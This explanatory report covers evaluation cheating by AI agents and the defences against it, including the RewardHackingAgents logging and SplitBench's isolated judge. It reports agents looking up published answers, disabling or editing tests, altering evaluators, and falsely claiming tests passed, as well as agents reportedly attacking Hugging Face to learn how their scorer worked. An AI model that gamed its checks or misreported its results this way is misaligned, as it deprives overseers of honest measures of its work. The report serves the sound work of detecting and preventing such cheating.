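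| Benchmark | What happened | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Agents found published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agents consulted newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agents disabled a check instead of fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Agents caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

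People confirmed the successful cases, but the search tool may have missed others. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, some agents edited the tests, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

CAISI distinguishes looking up an answer during an evaluation from having trained on it. A model can look up an answer even when the benchmark is newer than it is. Agents can also find answers without the internet. For example, CAISI accidentally left the answer to one Cybench task in a configuration file, and agents found it. Project histories can also contain later fixes.

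The effect can be larger than in the table. CAISI's *Background* reports that agents' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the changes that followed. Coding agents now work entirely offline, while agents on security tasks may install software and visit approved sites. CAISI also recommends removing project histories and leftover files that reveal solutions. These restrictions have a drawback, because agents also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, since the old Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up the answers.

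### Recording changes to the grader

An agent that can edit the scoring program doesn't need the answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built a benchmark that records both data leakage and changes to the evaluator. An agent tries to improve a machine-learning program in a fresh workspace, which also contains the held-out data and the evaluation program. The framework keeps three kinds of evidence:

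- a log of the files that the training program reads and writes, with a label for held-out data;
- a hash of the evaluation program, which changes if anyone edits it;
- the score reported in the workspace, alongside a score from a trusted reference program.

A difference between the two scores does not by itself count as cheating. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, they differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

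Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks under four levels of protection. The results were the same for both models and all three tasks.

| Protection | Changing the evaluator | Reading held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always worked | Always worked |
| Score computed by an untouched copy of the evaluator | Never worked | Always worked |
| Held-out files blocked during training | Always worked | Never worked |
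| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

These results mostly confirm that each defence works as designed. An owner needs both defences, because securing the evaluator does not protect the data.

The researchers also ran agents that had been asked only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluator in about half of the runs, and the log recorded no attempts to read held-out data. Neither figure is a good estimate for current agents, because the models were small and old. The larger was a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The study also pooled two agent designs, so one design might have tried to change the evaluator in every run and the other in none. The logger could miss files read by a separate process, so some attempts to read held-out data may have gone unrecorded.

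Scoring with an untouched evaluator made these agents' median run 25–31% longer. In the control runs, full protection added only about 2%.

### Separating the tests from the judge

Restoring the original test files before grading is not enough if the submission's code can influence the result while the tests run. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SplitBench, a framework that runs the submission in one place and judges its outputs in another.

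Suppose the task is to extend a small programming language so that it can select every second character of a string. One test supplies the string "abcdef" and expects "ace". Many benchmarks keep the input and the expected value together where the submission runs. SplitBench separates them:

1. The agent works in its own environment, using only the public materials.
2. SplitBench copies the agent's permitted changes onto a clean version of the project. Changes to the official tests stay behind.
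3. A fresh environment without internet access runs the program on "abcdef" and returns its output.
4. A separate judge, which alone holds the expected value, compares the output with "ace".

SplitBench treats everything returned in the third step as untrusted. A message that the tests passed has no effect, because the judge checks for the value "ace", not a verdict. In one of the researchers' checks, a submission falsely reported that every expected test had passed. The benchmark's native grader accepted the submission, but SplitBench rejected it.

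The submission reads the test inputs while it runs, but SplitBench destroys the environment afterwards and sends no results to the agent. If the owner then tells the developer the verdict, that is the only new information she receives, and the owner can count it against the query budget.

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a software-engineering collection called DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other tasks needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as a running service or a speed target. Both graders gave the same verdict on the same work in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the stricter design rarely changed the result for ordinary submissions.

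The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the graders. The native graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a conversion to SplitBench only after it rejected its attacks, which partly explains SplitBench's perfect result.

A later trial is better evidence. The attacking agent could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and its instructions were to pass without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts, or 75%. The other 42 passed for these reasons:

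| Reason for the pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original benchmark | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 5 |
| Correct outputs without the required implementation | 3 |
| Error in converting the task | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

Isolation cannot fix a test that checks too little. One of the original tests checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The trial is also a limited test of security, because the attacker was instructed not to break through the isolation itself and the model's own safeguards stopped another 12 attempts.

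SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that old features still work. Converting thousands of them would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the test program's own report for these tests. A false report could hide damage to an old feature, but it could not make the new feature's tests pass.

### What an evaluator can verify

Access logs let an evaluator check which files and websites an agent used, provided that the agent cannot edit them. A small sample of the records can easily miss rare events. If agents look up answers in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 random records has about a three in four chance of missing every case. CAISI therefore uses several language models to search all the records and has people check what they flag. The models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions, but they still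 cannot find routes that the logs don't record.

The owner can test isolated grading before relying on it. Houlamy and colleagues required each converted task to accept the reference solution, reject an unchanged project, and reject deliberately false reports. They still missed two conversion errors, one of which was a comment in the judge's code that stated the expected answer. A person should therefore also read the grading code.

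Tests written after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data, but the evaluator usually has to take the company's word for the cutoff. The release date is easier to verify, and a model whose weights have not changed since release cannot have trained on tests written later. However, even a newly written question may draw on source material the model has already seen, ask it to predict a discovery made before the cutoff, or follow a very familiar template (*Benchmark Contamination*, 2026). The facts behind the questions should be new too, unless the test is meant to measure recall.

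A fresh final tier is the most useful check when the owner writes the tests after the developer has frozen the submission, keeps them offline, and runs them once with an isolated judge. Secrecy doesn't prevent selective publication of the kind seen on Chatbot Arena, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes, so the owner should also register the submission before the run and publish its score whatever the result.
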